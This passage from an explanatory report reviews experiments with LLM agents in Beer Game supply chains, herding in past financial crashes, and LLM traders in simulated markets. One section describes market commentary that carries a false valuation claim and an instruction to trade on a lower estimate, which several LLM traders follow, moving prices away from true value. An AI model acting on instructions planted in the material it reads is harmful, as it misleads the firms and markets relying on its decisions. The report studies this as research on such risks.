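For the other models, the comparison depends on whether the benchmark is the average or the median student team. A few teams did very badly, with costs of up to 8,785, while the median team's cost was 1,735. GPT-5 mini without help beat the average by a third but did worse than the median team. Long and colleagues had already excluded a twelfth team, whose cost was 208,920. They describe the result as exceeding human experts, but the players were students rather than professional planners.

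More information did not always help the agents. Adding five weeks of past demand and an analysis of its volatility cut GPT-4o mini's cost to 2,171, but the more advanced models did worse with this added information than with current demand alone. Telling agents about stock levels and goods in transit helped little and often made the bullwhip effect worse.

The wording of the instructions mattered too. When Long and colleagues asked the agents to minimise a weighted average of backlog and holding costs instead of total costs, GPT-4o mini's cost fell by 44%. GPT-5 mini's cost rose by 22% and Qwen's by 70%, while Llama 4 Maverick's fell by 15%. These figures contradict the researchers' claim that the effect on advanced models was negligible. A vendor's standard wording, like its default settings, could therefore affect all its customers at once.

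### When identical runs give different results

LLMs usually choose their words partly at random, so the same model can give different answers to the same question. Long and colleagues ran a 25-week game 30 times with each of three models, keeping the demand, instructions and set-up the same. The standard deviation of total cost was 26% of the mean for Qwen, 45% for GPT-5 mini and 52% for Llama 4 Maverick. GPT-5 mini's worst run cost 8,644, more than twice its average of 3,927.

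Student teams varied even more. Among the six that played for 25 weeks and stayed in the comparison, the standard deviation was about 90% of the mean. But each team was a different group of people, whereas a firm that tests an AI system once might reasonably expect it to perform similarly the next time.

The runs differed more at some stages of the supply chain than at others. In Qwen's runs, the retailer's orders in week 15 were almost the same each time, the wholesaler's differed more, and the distributor's and factory's differed most. The differences at a given firm also grew over the weeks. Long and colleagues call this growth, upstream and over time, agent bullwhip. They measure it using the variance of one firm's orders in one week across the 30 runs. Agent bullwhip occurs when this variance is larger for the firm's supplier than for the firm, or when it rises from one week to the next.

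The differences between runs grow because each order changes the situation the agent faces when it places later ones. If the wholesaler orders two extra cases in week 3 of one run, it has more stock in week 6 than in the other runs. The agent then reads a different description and sends the distributor a different order.

The ordinary bullwhip ratio can't separate this randomness from the effect of changing demand. Long and colleagues therefore split the variance of a firm's orders into two parts:

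total variance = variance of the average order across demand patterns + average variance between runs with the same demand

Suppose customers buy either 4 or 8 cases a week, with equal probability. When they buy 4, the factory orders 2 in half the runs and 6 in the other half. When they buy 8, it orders 6 in half the runs and 14 in the other half. Its average orders are 4 and 10, and the variance of these averages, 9, is the demand-driven variance. The variance between runs is 4 when customers buy 4 cases and 16 when they buy 8, so the decision-driven variance is the average of the two, 10. The total variance is 19, and more than half of it comes from differences between runs with the same demand.

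Long and colleagues tested this by holding customer demand at four cases a week. The agents' orders still differed between runs, and the differences were again larger upstream and in later weeks. Standard remedies such as sharing sales data or smoothing forecasts mainly reduce the variation caused by demand, so much of the agents' own randomness remains.

A simplified model in the same paper shows how small random decisions can accumulate. Suppose each firm's stock target is off by a random amount each week, with a standard deviation of one case. An extra case ordered this week means one fewer next week, so the retailer's orders have a standard deviation of about 1.4 cases. If each firm also multiplies the variance of the orders it receives by 2.87, as exponential smoothing did in an earlier example, the standard deviation of the factory's orders is at least 8.4 cases. It would still be about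 2.8 cases if the firms' forecasts hardly reacted to recent orders.

### Why voting failed

A common way to make an LLM's answers more consistent is to ask it the same question many times and use the most frequent answer. Long and colleagues had each agent choose every order this way, first with 10 samples and then with 100. The runs still differed substantially, and extreme orders still occurred. Using the median answer instead gave similar results.

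Long and colleagues conclude that the problem is how the agents order, rather than random variation in single answers. The models overreact to backlogs and neglect beer already on order, so extra samples can repeat the same faulty reasoning. This explanation is incomplete, because a mistake that every sample makes would be the same in every run and so would not explain why runs differ. The simplified model doesn't explain the failure either, because in it, halving the variance of each agent's random decisions would halve the decision-driven variance at every stage. More probably, the agents overreact to even the small differences that remain after a vote, and these become large after a few weeks.

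### Spending caps and further training

Two changes did make the runs more alike. The first was a cap on agents' total spending, set at twice total customer demand. The second was reinforcement learning, which trains a model by trial and error. In each round, the model played a group of simulated games against random demand. The training then made decisions more likely if they led to lower costs than in the other games, and less likely if they led to higher costs. One model learned from the experience of all four firms, and a separate copy of it then ran each firm.

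The table shows the results for the small model Qwen-3 4B over 30 runs of the 25-week game.

| | Average cost | Standard deviation as a share of the mean | Worst run |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 1,585 | 26% | 2,847 |
| Spending cap | about 1,240 | 12% | about 1,570 |
| Training on all four firms | 952 | 13% | 1,353 |

Adding the cap to the trained model improved results only slightly. The cap is much easier to use, because it works with models that a firm can't retrain, such as OpenAI's. But in these tests it relied on total customer demand over the whole game, which no real firm knows in advance. Long and colleagues acknowledge that a loose cap gives little protection and that a tight one could stop a firm from responding to a real rise in demand.

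Long and colleagues also trained a separate model for each firm, using only that firm's costs. The supply chain then cost more to run than it had with the untrained model, and extreme orders remained. They take this as evidence that firms need to share cost information to train reliable agents. However, the most successful version of the joint training also judged each decision by the costs of the firm that made it. The clearest difference was that the jointly trained model had learned from all four positions. In this case, using the same model throughout the supply chain made the chain steadier.

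### Bullwhip without any forecasting problem

In *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity* (Jiang, Hong and colleagues, 2026), the agents knew that customers bought a random number of cases between zero and eight each week. The best forecast was therefore always four, so any amplification had to come from how the agents turned that forecast into orders.

Order variance still rose along the chain, by 74% to 82% depending on the model. The models included two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5, which work through a problem in text before answering, and two non-reasoning models, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4.1. The table compares results from teams in which all four agents used the same model with results from two earlier experiments with people.

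| Team | Average order variance | Median | Median when firms share stock information |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 39 | 19 | 11 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 29 | 12 | 10 |
| GPT-4.1 | 58 | 23 | 21 |
| GPT-5 | 31 | 14 | 12 |
| People, University of Texas at Dallas | 8,434 | 20 | 18 |
| People, University of Wisconsin–Madison | 1,148 | 31 | 20 |

On average, the agents were far more stable than people, as Jiang and colleagues say, but a few extreme human players account for most of the difference. The medians for people and AI teams are much closer, and GPT-4.1 had a higher median than the players in Texas. For comparison, the variance of customer demand was 6.7.

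Other research has found the same lack of extremes. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (Zhang, Zhang and Zhao, 2025) tested non-reasoning LLMs on the tasks from nine published operations management experiments, including one on the bullwhip effect. The models usually reproduced the main finding of each experiment but not the spread of people's answers. A firm that replaces its planners with an LLM may therefore avoid the worst human mistakes but still make the common ones.

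One of those common mistakes was the one Sterman had identified. Jiang and colleagues estimated that, in every set-up, the agents' orders responded less to beer on the way than to beer in stock. A careful player should cut its order by the same amount for either, because both will be available to meet future demand. A simple rule that set a stock target from average recent demand and counted incoming deliveries produced no statistically significant bullwhip effect.

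### Better agents in the wrong place

Jiang and colleagues also replaced one agent in a team of non-reasoning models with a reasoning model. This brought a moderate improvement at the retailer, but at any of the other three firms it made orders more variable than in the original team. The upgraded firm's own costs fell, but the chain's total costs rose. The new agent still relied on the distorted orders it received and neglected beer already on its way to the firm. When all the firms shared information about stock and backlogs, orders became steadier in every mixed team.

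A firm that upgrades its planning system might see its costs fall and consider the upgrade a success, even though its suppliers and customers pay more.

A second experiment by the same research group was more encouraging. In *LLM-based Agents in Supply Chain Games*, Jiang, Hong and colleagues (2026) started with a team run by the small model Llama 3.1-8B and switched two neighbouring agents to a stronger model from DeepSeek or Qwen. Orders became steadier, with variance close to that of an all-Qwen team. But the two upgraded agents also shared information with each other, so the improvement may not have come from their ability alone.

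In that experiment, when a team used a single model, sharing information between just two neighbouring firms brought benefits comparable to sharing among all four. This matters because firms often refuse to reveal their stock levels to the whole chain. DeepSeek's orders varied less than Qwen's or Llama's whether the firms shared all, some or none of their information.

### Good single decisions and poor chains

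Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *AIM-Bench*, tested five models without extended reasoning on several inventory problems. In the simplest, a shop decides how much to buy for a single day without knowing how much it will sell. People tend to order too close to average demand, even when a high or low profit margin makes a different amount better. All the models except Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite showed this bias to some degree.

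All five models produced a bullwhip effect in the Beer Game, and Gemini's was the largest. Zhao and colleagues reported ratios of 19 and 29 for Gemini, comparing the standard deviations of neighbouring firms. The bullwhip ratio compares variances instead, so a value of 19 corresponds to a bullwhip ratio of about 370. Testing how well a model makes a single purchase may therefore reveal little about how it will behave in a supply chain.

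Sharing information reduced the effect substantially. For Qwen-2.5-72B, the two reported ratios fell from 14 and 23 to 4 and 11. GPT-4o's ratios fell almost to zero, but Zhao and colleagues found that the model had begun to copy its partners' orders, which can make a chain look stable even when the orders are wrong.

### Whether newer models explain the clashes

In the experiments by Long and colleagues, supply chains run by newer models often had much lower costs. Costs were 70% lower with GPT-5 mini, a reasoning model, than with GPT-4o mini. These results are not enough to conclude that the bullwhip effect in AIM-Bench came from older models and will disappear as models improve.

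The results from *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity* count against this. The reasoning models had lower costs overall and smaller swings in orders at every stage, but the swings grew from one stage to the next about as much as they did with the other models. This amplification was 74.3% with GPT-5 and 74.2% with GPT-4.1, and 80% with DeepSeek-R1 compared with 82% with DeepSeek-V3.

The newest or largest models did not always do best either. In Long and colleagues' experiments, the agent with the lowest costs used a small Qwen model. They call it Qwen-3 4B in the text, but their appendix lists the same 20-week results under Qwen2.5 3B, an older model without extended reasoning. If the appendix is right, one of the least advanced models in the test got the best score in the comparison with students.

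Long and colleagues found that sharing data on stock and goods in transit often made results worse, while Jiang and colleagues found that sharing stock and backlog data steadied orders in every team. Model generation doesn't explain this disagreement either, because both groups tested models from the GPT-5 family. But demand rose suddenly and permanently in one experiment, while the agents in the other knew exactly how demand would vary. The researchers also used different instructions and focused on different outcomes, total cost in one experiment and order variance in the other. Any of these differences could be responsible, and no experiment has changed them one at a time.

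The most dramatic failure came from a programming flaw and had little to do with LLMs. In *The Collaboration Paradox*, Dhar (2025) simulated a supplier, a manufacturer and a retailer. When an AI system managed stock for the whole chain, it often met less than 5% of customer demand, compared with about 11% under a fixed order-up-to rule. The manufacturer ordered goods on the retailer's behalf but had no procedure for sending them on, so stock piled up in its warehouse and the retailer ran out.

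After the flaw was corrected and new stock targets were set, the system met all customer demand. In the main experiment, however, an ordinary program replaced the LLM's strategy-writing step to keep the results repeatable. The 11% baseline is also suspicious, because an order-up-to rule with a sensible target should meet most demand. Dhar's experiment is best read as a warning about the software that connects AI agents, because even a well-chosen stock target doesn't help if the goods don't move.

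### What a single chain leaves out

None of these experiments had many competing firms run the same model and order from a shared supplier. In the Beer Game, each firm has only one customer, so there are no rivals whose errors could add up. AIM-Bench comes closest, with a central warehouse that supplies several smaller ones. But the smaller warehouses do not compete, and Zhao and colleagues report costs, shortages and stock turnover, not whether the orders moved together. The fifty AI shippers in the trucking simulation competed for the same suppliers, but they held no stock and faced no delivery delays.

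Long and colleagues' repeated runs are limited evidence of what might happen if many firms used the same model. Each run is like a separate firm using the model in the same circumstances, and the Qwen retailers placed almost the same orders every time. Thirty rival retailers in those circumstances would have sent a shared wholesaler nearly identical orders. That would do no harm if the orders were right. Real retailers would also have different sales and stock levels, so their orders might be less alike.

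Random differences between runs would matter less to a supplier shared by many retailers than they do within one chain, because independent differences between the retailers' orders largely cancel. If all the retailers order too much because their systems neglect goods already ordered but not yet delivered, the excess orders add up. Agent bullwhip is therefore mainly a risk to the individual chain, while a shared flaw in the control rule could affect a whole industry.

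To measure that risk, researchers could simulate fifty retailers that have separate sales records but share one supplier. They could run the simulation once with every retailer using the same model and once with the retailers using several different models. If total orders to the supplier swung more in the single-model run, even though each retailer's orders were no more variable, the similarity of the retailers' systems would be the likely cause.

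## How similar risk models turned shocks into financial crises

Banks and investment funds were using formulas and computers to decide when to sell decades before researchers tested LLMs on the Beer Game. In four crashes between 1987 and 2010, such selling overwhelmed a market. Many firms followed similar models in some of these crashes, but in others they only held the same assets or had similar risk limits.

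### The forced-selling loop

Suppose bad news lowers a share's price by 2%. Some holders reach the largest loss they allow themselves, so they sell. Their sales push the price lower, more holders reach their limits, and they sell too. If each 1% fall triggers sales that lower the price by a further g%, the first round of selling lowers the price by 2g%, the next by 2g²%, and so on:

total fall = 2 + 2g + 2g² + … = 2/(1 − g)

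The total fall is 4% if the feedback gain, g, is 0.5, and 20% if it is 0.9. Small changes in the gain matter most when it is already high. Raising it from 0.5 to 0.6 adds one percentage point to the fall, but raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 adds ten.

Similar models can raise the gain by removing buyers as well as by adding sellers. Suppose every $100 million of sales lowers the price by 0.5%, and ten funds each sell $18 million after a 1% fall. The gain is then 0.9. If four of the ten used models that led them to buy $18 million each instead, net sales would be $36 million. The gain would be 0.18, and the 2% shock would lead to a total fall of 2.4%.

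Funds can also sell together because they set their loss limits at the same level. Suppose five funds would each lower the price by one percentage point if they sold. If their limits are 2%, 4%, 6%, 8% and 10%, a 2% shock makes one fund sell, and the price ends 3% down. If all five limits are 2%, every fund sells and the price ends 7% down. But if all five are 3%, no fund sells, so identical limits can either enlarge a sell-off or prevent it.

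Borrowing makes the loop much stronger. Suppose a fund holds $100 million in shares, bought with $10 million of its own money and $90 million of borrowed money, and its lender limits its holdings to ten times its own money. If the shares fall 1%, the fund loses $1 million. With $9 million of its own money left, it can hold only $90 million in shares, so it must sell $9 million of the $99 million it still has. A fund with $100 million in shares and no debt would also lose $1 million but would not have to sell anything.

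### Risk limits that change the risk they measure

Many banks set their limits using value-at-risk, the loss a portfolio should exceed on only a small proportion of days, such as one in a hundred. Suppose a bank caps this figure at $10 million. If it estimates from recent prices that shares would lose 2% on a one-in-a-hundred day, it can hold $500 million of them. If prices become more volatile and the estimate rises to 4%, it can hold only $250 million and has to sell half. Other banks with similar models and the same price records will sell too, which makes prices more volatile and raises the estimate again.

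In *The Emperor has no Clothes*, Danielsson (2000) criticised value-at-risk because the market data fed into its models depend on how people in the market behave. The economist Avinash Persaud made a similar argument about banks that all watch the same measures of risk. In *Endogenous Risk*, Danielsson and Shin (2002) compared the problem to poker, where the outcome depends on what the other players do. In roulette, by contrast, bets do not affect where the ball lands, so a player can estimate the odds from past spins.

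Their other comparison is London's Millennium Bridge, which began to sway violently on its opening day in June 2000. When the bridge moved, everyone shifted their weight at the same moment to keep their balance, which pushed it further. This synchronized thousands of people who would otherwise have walked out of step. The engineers later found that the movement grew only slightly as the crowd rose to 156 people, then increased sharply when ten more stepped on.

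Danielsson, Shin and Zigrand (2010), in *Endogenous and Systemic Risk*, express the idea mathematically. The risk that traders perceive affects how they trade, and their trading affects the actual risk, so the market settles where the two are equal. Suppose news alone would move prices by 0.5% on a typical day, and every percentage point of movement that traders expect adds another half point through their own trading:

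actual movement = 0.5 + 0.5 × expected movement

The two are equal at 1%. If the news is the same but traders respond more strongly, so that each expected point adds 0.8, they are equal at 2.5%.

Each bank's caution can therefore make a crisis worse for all of them, much as diversification can make banks more likely to fail together. *Endogenous and Systemic Risk* adds that the same process can hide danger in good times. When measured risk is low, banks take on more risk, and their active trading keeps prices steady but makes extreme falls larger.

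British regulators acted on this concern after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Life insurers normally had to show they could survive a further 25% fall in share prices. The regulators suspended this test for several weeks because insurers that failed it might have had to sell shares into a falling market.

Danielsson and Shin accept that the roulette view does little harm when markets are calm and traders hold varied opinions. Their evidence for the poker view comes mainly from past crises, in which the effect of similar models is hard to separate from other causes.

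### Portfolio insurance in October 1987

On Monday 19 October 1987, the Dow Jones index of leading American shares fell 22.6%. On the worst day of the 1929 crash, it had fallen 12.8%. Many large investors were using portfolio insurance, a method of limiting losses by selling shares as prices fall.

The method imitates a put option, which gives its owner the right to sell a share at a fixed price and so gains value when the share falls. Suppose an option on one share gains 30 cents for each dollar the share loses. A fund with 100 shares can get similar protection by selling 30 of them and keeping the cash. After a large fall, the option might gain 50 cents for each further dollar lost, so the fund must sell another 20 shares. The imitation is accurate only if the fund trades after every small price change, but many funds adjusted their holdings just once a day.

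According to Danielsson and Shin, formal portfolio insurance programmes held about $100 billion, or 3% of the market. A former investigator puts the figure at $60 billion to $90 billion in stories.finance's *Investigating the 1987 Stock Market Crash*. Neither figure includes the money of investors who simply left instructions to sell if a price fell below a certain level.

The Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms (1988), the official inquiry led by Nicholas Brady, found that a large trade deficit and a proposed tax law started the decline. The market fell about 10% from Wednesday to Friday. According to Danielsson and Shin, the insurers' formulas then required about $12 billion of sales, but the insurers had sold only $4 billion, so they still had a large backlog when trading opened on Monday. That day, three insurers sold almost $2 billion of shares, and three sold futures equivalent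 to another $2.8 billion. The task force called this "mechanical, price-insensitive selling". Other investors sold ahead of the further sales they expected from the insurers.

The futures were contracts whose value followed a share index. The Boston Fed's *Stock Market Crashes* (1993) describes the popular "cascade theory", in which the insurers' sales pushed futures below the price of the shares in the index. Traders then bought the cheap futures and sold the shares, which lowered share prices and led the insurers to sell again.

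The American futures regulator, the CFTC (1988), rejected this explanation of the crash. It argued that the theory relied on assumptions that might not match how people traded. In its view, the gap between futures and share prices was a brief technical effect of investors deciding that shares were worth less, and did not cause that decision.

The size of the insurers' sales gives the critics some support. Monday's sales came to about 0.15% of the value of the market, so they could have caused most of the crash only if their effect on prices was enormous. According to the economist Merton Miller, quoted in *Crash Showed Danger of Insured Assets*, it might have been, because other investors could not tell that the insurers were selling by formula and may have thought that they had bad news. *Portfolio Insurance and Other Investor Fashions* (Shiller, 1988) describes the method as one of several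 investor fashions behind the crash. The insurers probably made the fall faster and deeper, but the evidence does not show by how much.

The insurers did share a model, but it contained no forecast of share prices. It was purely a control rule.

### Long-Term Capital Management in 1998

Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM) was an American hedge fund that bet on small price differences between similar investments. For example, older US government bonds were slightly cheaper than newly issued ones because they were harder to trade. A fund could buy the old bonds and short the new ones, which means selling borrowed bonds and buying them back later. If the prices converged, the fund made a small profit, which it could increase by borrowing money to make larger trades.

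Danielsson and Shin describe how this success attracted imitators, including trading desks at the big investment banks. As more money went into the same trades, the price differences narrowed and profits shrank, so the funds borrowed more. In July 1998 the investment bank Salomon Brothers closed its desk for these bond trades. As traders closed such positions, they sold what other funds owned and bought what those funds had sold short, so all of them lost money.

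On 17 August Russia defaulted on some of its debt, and investors everywhere rushed into the safest bonds, which widened the price differences. Lenders made margin calls, demanding more cash as security for their loans, and funds had to close trades to raise it, which widened the differences further. LTCM lost $550 million on 21 August alone (Khandani and Lo, 2007, *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?*). In late September, news broke that a consortium was bailing out the fund.

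Danielsson and Shin argue that with so many funds in the same trades and so much borrowing, some small shock was almost certain to set off LTCM's collapse. Another view is that LTCM was unlucky, because so many unusual price movements rarely happen together. Danielsson and Shin's "almost certain" is easy to say afterwards, but their account does explain why trades in different kinds of bonds all lost money together, since the trades had owners in common who needed cash.

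LTCM and its imitators did not need the same software to take the same position, because they could copy one another or notice the same price differences. A shared expectation had a similar effect on currencies that October. Most traders expected the yen to weaken, so many had borrowed yen to buy dollar investments. When the dollar began to fall, they hurried to repay their loans, and the dollar dropped from 131 yen to 112 in two days.

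### Quantitative funds in August 2007

In the second week of August 2007, several hedge funds that chose shares by computer had losses far larger than any in their records. Most were market-neutral, meaning they bought some shares and sold short an equal value of others so that a general rise or fall in the market would not affect them. The funds lost heavily on Tuesday and Wednesday, even though the broad American market rose on both days.

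Khandani and Lo had no access to the funds' records, so they simulated a simple strategy of the same type. Each day it bought the shares that had done worse than average the day before and sold short those that had done better. The strategy's average return fell from 0.57% a day in 1998 to 0.15% in 2006, and they calculated that a fund needed about four times as much leverage to earn what it had before. The table shows the simulated returns with and without this extra leverage.

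| August 2007 | Basic strategy | With the extra leverage |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday 7 | −1.2% | −4.6% |
| Wednesday 8 | −2.8% | −11.3% |
| Thursday 9 | −2.9% | −11.4% |
| Friday 10 | +5.9% | +23.7% |

A fund that kept its positions all week would have lost less than 2%, even with the leverage, but a fund that cut them on Thursday would have taken most of the loss and missed much of the recovery.

Khandani and Lo suggest that a large fund or bank sold a market-neutral portfolio in a hurry, perhaps to cover losses on mortgage investments. This moved prices against every fund with similar holdings, and those funds then reduced their own positions. The quick rebound supports this explanation, because prices would probably have stayed down if the companies had become less valuable.

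The funds had similar holdings partly because they had searched the same historical data and found the same patterns. Many also used risk models from a few vendors, such as MSCI/BARRA, Northfield and APT, and Khandani and Lo think this almost certainly gave them common exposures. But shared positions are enough to cause such losses, whatever the reason for choosing them. Khandani and Lo imagine many funds buying shares with odd identification numbers and shorting those with even ones. If one large fund closes its positions quickly, all the others lose money.

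The same simulated strategy had shown almost no sign of trouble in August 1998, when LTCM was collapsing. Khandani and Lo offer three possible reasons: fewer firms then traded both bonds and shares, less money followed such strategies, and the funds using them borrowed less.

They call their conclusions tentative because these rest on indirect evidence and one simple strategy. In a later paper, Khandani and Lo (2011) found that the trouble had begun in July. They also added a second cause, the sudden withdrawal, starting on 8 August, of money for market-making, the business of standing ready to buy and sell. With fewer market-makers, each sale would move prices further, which would raise the gain even if the funds sold no more than before.

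The rebound suggests that the funds' models were still right about which shares were cheap. The funds had misjudged the risk that others with the same holdings would sell. Checking each model's share-price forecasts would not have revealed that mistake.

### The flash crash of May 2010

On 6 May 2010, American share indices fell 9% within half an hour, a loss of more than $1 trillion in value, according to MIT Sloan Management Review's *Can High-Frequency Trading Drive the Stock Market Off a Cliff?*. Most prices had recovered by 3:08 p.m.

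*The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes the regulators' account of how the crash started. At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company began using an automated program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. The program aimed to sell an amount equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. Trading grew heavier as prices fell, so this rule made the program sell faster in a worsening market.

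High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within seconds, bought some of the contracts, as did other short-term traders. But Kirilenko and colleagues found that their combined holdings never exceeded 6,000 contracts, 8% of what the company wanted to sell. By 2:45 p.m. offers to buy had shrunk to less than 1% of their level that morning. The exchange's software paused trading for five seconds, and the futures price then steadied and began to recover. Some individual shares kept falling, and more than 20,000 trades went through at prices at least 60% above or below those of a few minutes earlier.

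Researchers still disagree about the causes. In an earlier version of their paper, Kirilenko and colleagues (2011) concluded that high-frequency traders did not trigger the crash but made it worse. In the published version, they emphasise that these traders followed the same pattern as on the previous three days. They also list other accounts. One team found abnormal trading in the hours before the crash, while another argued that the usual link between futures and share prices may have broken down. The data company Nanex disputed that the large seller had submitted any orders for immediate execution, but other researchers found that half of the seller's orders were of that type.

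The crash began with one seller whose control rule ignored the price. It did not require a shared forecasting model or a shared position. The traders on the other side had only one thing in common, a kind of risk limit that kept their holdings small. More varied forecasts across firms would probably have done little to prevent the crash.

### Insurers that share catastrophe models

A simulation can compare what happens when firms use similar models with what happens when they use more varied ones, which the historical record of these crashes does not allow. *A simulation of the insurance industry* (Heinrich, Sabuco and Farmer, 2019) models insurers that cover property against disasters such as hurricanes and earthquakes. Real insurers buy their risk models from very few vendors. In a survey in Bermuda, the share of firms relying on a single vendor's model rose from 39% in 2011 to 59% in 2017.

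The simulated world has four regions and up to four risk models. Each model underestimates the risk in one region and overestimates it in the other three, so all four are equally accurate overall. Each insurer uses one model to decide whether it has enough capital to sell another policy. Heinrich and colleagues ran the simulation 400 times with all insurers using the same model, and 400 times each with the insurers divided among two, three and four models. The four sets of runs had the same disasters, with the same sizes and timing, so only the number of models differed.

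The table counts the waves of bankruptcies in which more than 10% of firms failed. Reinsurance is the insurance that insurers buy for themselves.

| Models in use | With reinsurance | Without reinsurance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,212 | 4,385 |
| 2 | 3,013 | 2,453 |
| 3 | 1,981 | 1,686 |
| 4 | 1,561 | 1,229 |

With reinsurance, using four risk models instead of one cut the number of large bankruptcy waves by 63%. The total number of waves hardly changed, so sharing a model mainly made more insurers fail at the same time. When every insurer's model underestimated the risk in the same region, they all held too little capital to cover a disaster there. With four models, there were also about 68 insurers on average instead of 52, and fewer properties went uninsured.

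Reinsurance reduced the harm from sharing a single model. But whenever firms used two or more models, it increased the number of large waves of failures, because a reinsurer's failure can cause its customers to fail too.

The amount of spare capital mattered even more than the number of models. When Heinrich and colleagues halved this safety margin, the number of large waves of failures rose to 22,486 with one model and 10,323 with four. An industry using four models with the halved margin therefore had more than twice as many large waves as one using a single model with the full margin.

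The simulation probably overstates the benefit of variety. Wherever one of its four models underestimates risk, the other three overestimate it, but real models built from the same records may all underestimate risk in the same region. Many real insurers also combine two vendors' models, while each simulated firm uses only one. Heinrich and colleagues describe their world as entirely hypothetical because they did not fit it to data from insurance markets.

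In one respect, however, the simulation may understate the danger for financial markets. Insurers do not affect the risk of a disaster, as Khandani and Lo point out, but funds can make a fall in share prices larger if they all underestimate it.

### From funds to AI planning systems

The forced-selling loop depends on when firms sell and how far their sales move the price, not on the software they use. AI trading systems could set it off just as simple formulas did in 1987. A regulator that looked only at firms' forecasting models would miss funds that have only a value-at-risk limit in common.

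AI systems might also weaken the loop by recognising forced sales and buying while prices are low, as some investors may have done on the Friday of the August 2007 crisis. The buyer would still need cash and the ability to survive further losses while it waited for prices to recover. Researchers have begun to test how AI traders behave in simulated markets.

Most supply chains lack the two features that made these crashes so fast: leverage that can force a sale within hours, and instant resale. A retailer that orders 160 fans instead of 110 has tied up money in stock, but it does not usually face a margin call when the price of fans falls. It also cannot sell the extra fans back to the factory in seconds, so it orders less the next time or cuts its prices over several weeks.

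Goods that are easy to resell and that dealers buy with borrowed money are more like financial assets. For example, if the price of memory chips fell sharply, lenders might ask dealers who had hoarded chips on credit to repay, and the dealers would have to sell at the same time.

For ordinary goods, the slower pace gives managers time to notice a shared mistake before it grows but also delays the recovery. In August 2007, share prices could rebound in a day because investors could buy as soon as the shares looked cheap. Twenty retailers left with too many unsold fans in October may have to wait until the next summer to sell them.

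## Experiments with AI traders in simulated markets

In a simulated market, economists choose a share's true value, so they can measure whether AI traders push the price towards or away from it. After a real crash, they can only estimate what a share was worth.

Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, studied LLM traders in a simulated market. They conclude that more capable models trade more alike, which can make a market less stable. Other experiments seem to contradict this, because their AI traders ignored the crowd or disagreed with one another. The information given to traders differed greatly between experiments, which explains much of the conflict.

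### Whether stronger models trade more alike

Ross and colleagues first gave seven LLMs the same 64 trading scenarios. The scenarios differed in how far the price was from the share's true value, which way the price had been moving, how volatile it was, and what analysts thought. Each model answered every scenario five times, and the researchers averaged the answers.

Buying an underpriced share helps to correct its price, so Ross and colleagues separated each model's response to mispricing from the rest of its trading. Suppose a model usually buys 10 shares for every dollar a share is underpriced. If the share is underpriced by $10 and the model buys 130 shares, the extra 30 are the residual. If two models tend to have positive residuals in the same scenarios, they are trading alike for some reason other than the mispricing.

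Residuals correlated more strongly between more capable models, whether Ross and colleagues measured capability with MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, or with Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two chatbots' answers. Having the same developer did not significantly predict the correlation. A single model's residuals had a variance of 0.021, and the variance floor, the part that averaging across models can't remove, was 0.010. Averaging such models would therefore shrink the typical residual by at most about 30%, however many were used.

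The test for a developer effect could easily have missed a real one, because only three of the 21 pairs came from the same company. The link with capability is also less certain than the statistics suggest. Each model appears in six pairs, so the 21 correlations are not independent. Weaker models may also answer more erratically, which would lower their correlations even if they had the same tendencies as the stronger ones.

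Nor is a residual necessarily an error. Ross and colleagues accept that residuals can reflect sound reasoning.

### More AI traders, more accurate prices

Ross and colleagues then ran a market for a single share over 100 rounds. The share's true value started at 100, jumped to 120 after a third of the rounds and fell to 90 after two thirds. Some traders bought and sold at random, while the rest were copies of one LLM. The price rose when traders as a group bought more than they sold, and fell when they sold more.

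The price stayed closer to the true value as the share of LLM traders rose. When every trader was an LLM, the average gap was about 1.3 for Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, 1.7 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 2.1 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Sonnet had the highest capability scores of the three but also the largest gap, because it traded more cautiously. Its orders grew by about 1.15 shares for each point of mispricing, compared with 1.5 for Gemini.

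This experiment made the task easy by giving each LLM an estimate of the share's true value with only some random error. The random traders ignored value. The researchers in effect supplied the forecast and tested only the control rule, so the results show that LLMs trade sensibly on a good estimate, but not that they could produce one.

### The same false commentary for everyone

In the last experiment, every LLM trader also read eight market comments in each round. In one version, the comments were ordinary and expressed differing views. In the other, all eight included a claim that the estimate of the share's value was 25% to 30% too high and an instruction to use a lower one.

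Suppose the estimate of a share's value is 120, which is correct, and the price is 100. A trader who believes the estimate is 25% too high will value the share at 96 and sell it, when buying would have been right. Markets with more LLM traders received more such orders. When all the traders were LLMs, the average gap between price and value was five to seven times as large as in a market of random traders.

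Every order the LLMs placed moved the price towards the true value when the comments were ordinary. With false comments, the share of orders that did so fell to 68% for Gemini, 54% for Haiku and 42% for Sonnet. The most capable model was misled most often, which fits the paper's title. But three models are too few to establish a trend, and Sonnet may simply have been better at following the instructions in the commentary.

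The main weakness of the experiment is that the commentary specified which estimate to trade on, as well as giving the traders bad news to interpret. The experiment therefore shows that a false message can mislead many LLMs at once, but it provides little evidence about whether they would independently misread the same true news. Real investors would also rarely see eight sources agree in every round with nobody contradicting them.

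Other design choices made joint mistakes more likely. Unlike real funds, the traders started with similar portfolios, so they ran out of cash or shares at about the same time and then had to change their behaviour together. Ross and colleagues identify this in their appendix as the main source of shared behaviour that does not depend on the model.

Each market also contained only one family of LLM, so the experiments did not test whether a mixture would have done better. Ross and colleagues warn that using more providers would not address the main cause of correlated trading, but their evidence is limited to the 64 scenarios and three same-company pairs. Mixing models would probably not have helped much against the false commentary, since it misled all three models in separate markets.

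Two other papers also emphasize what agents share besides their model. Song, in *Information Homogenization Induces Herding in Retrieval-Augmented LLM Agent Markets*, studies agents that look up documents before they decide, and attributes herding to overlap in the documents they find. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that varied models do not solve the problem when agents follow the crowd, and that the agents need to interact in separate environments.

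### Traders that ignore the crowd

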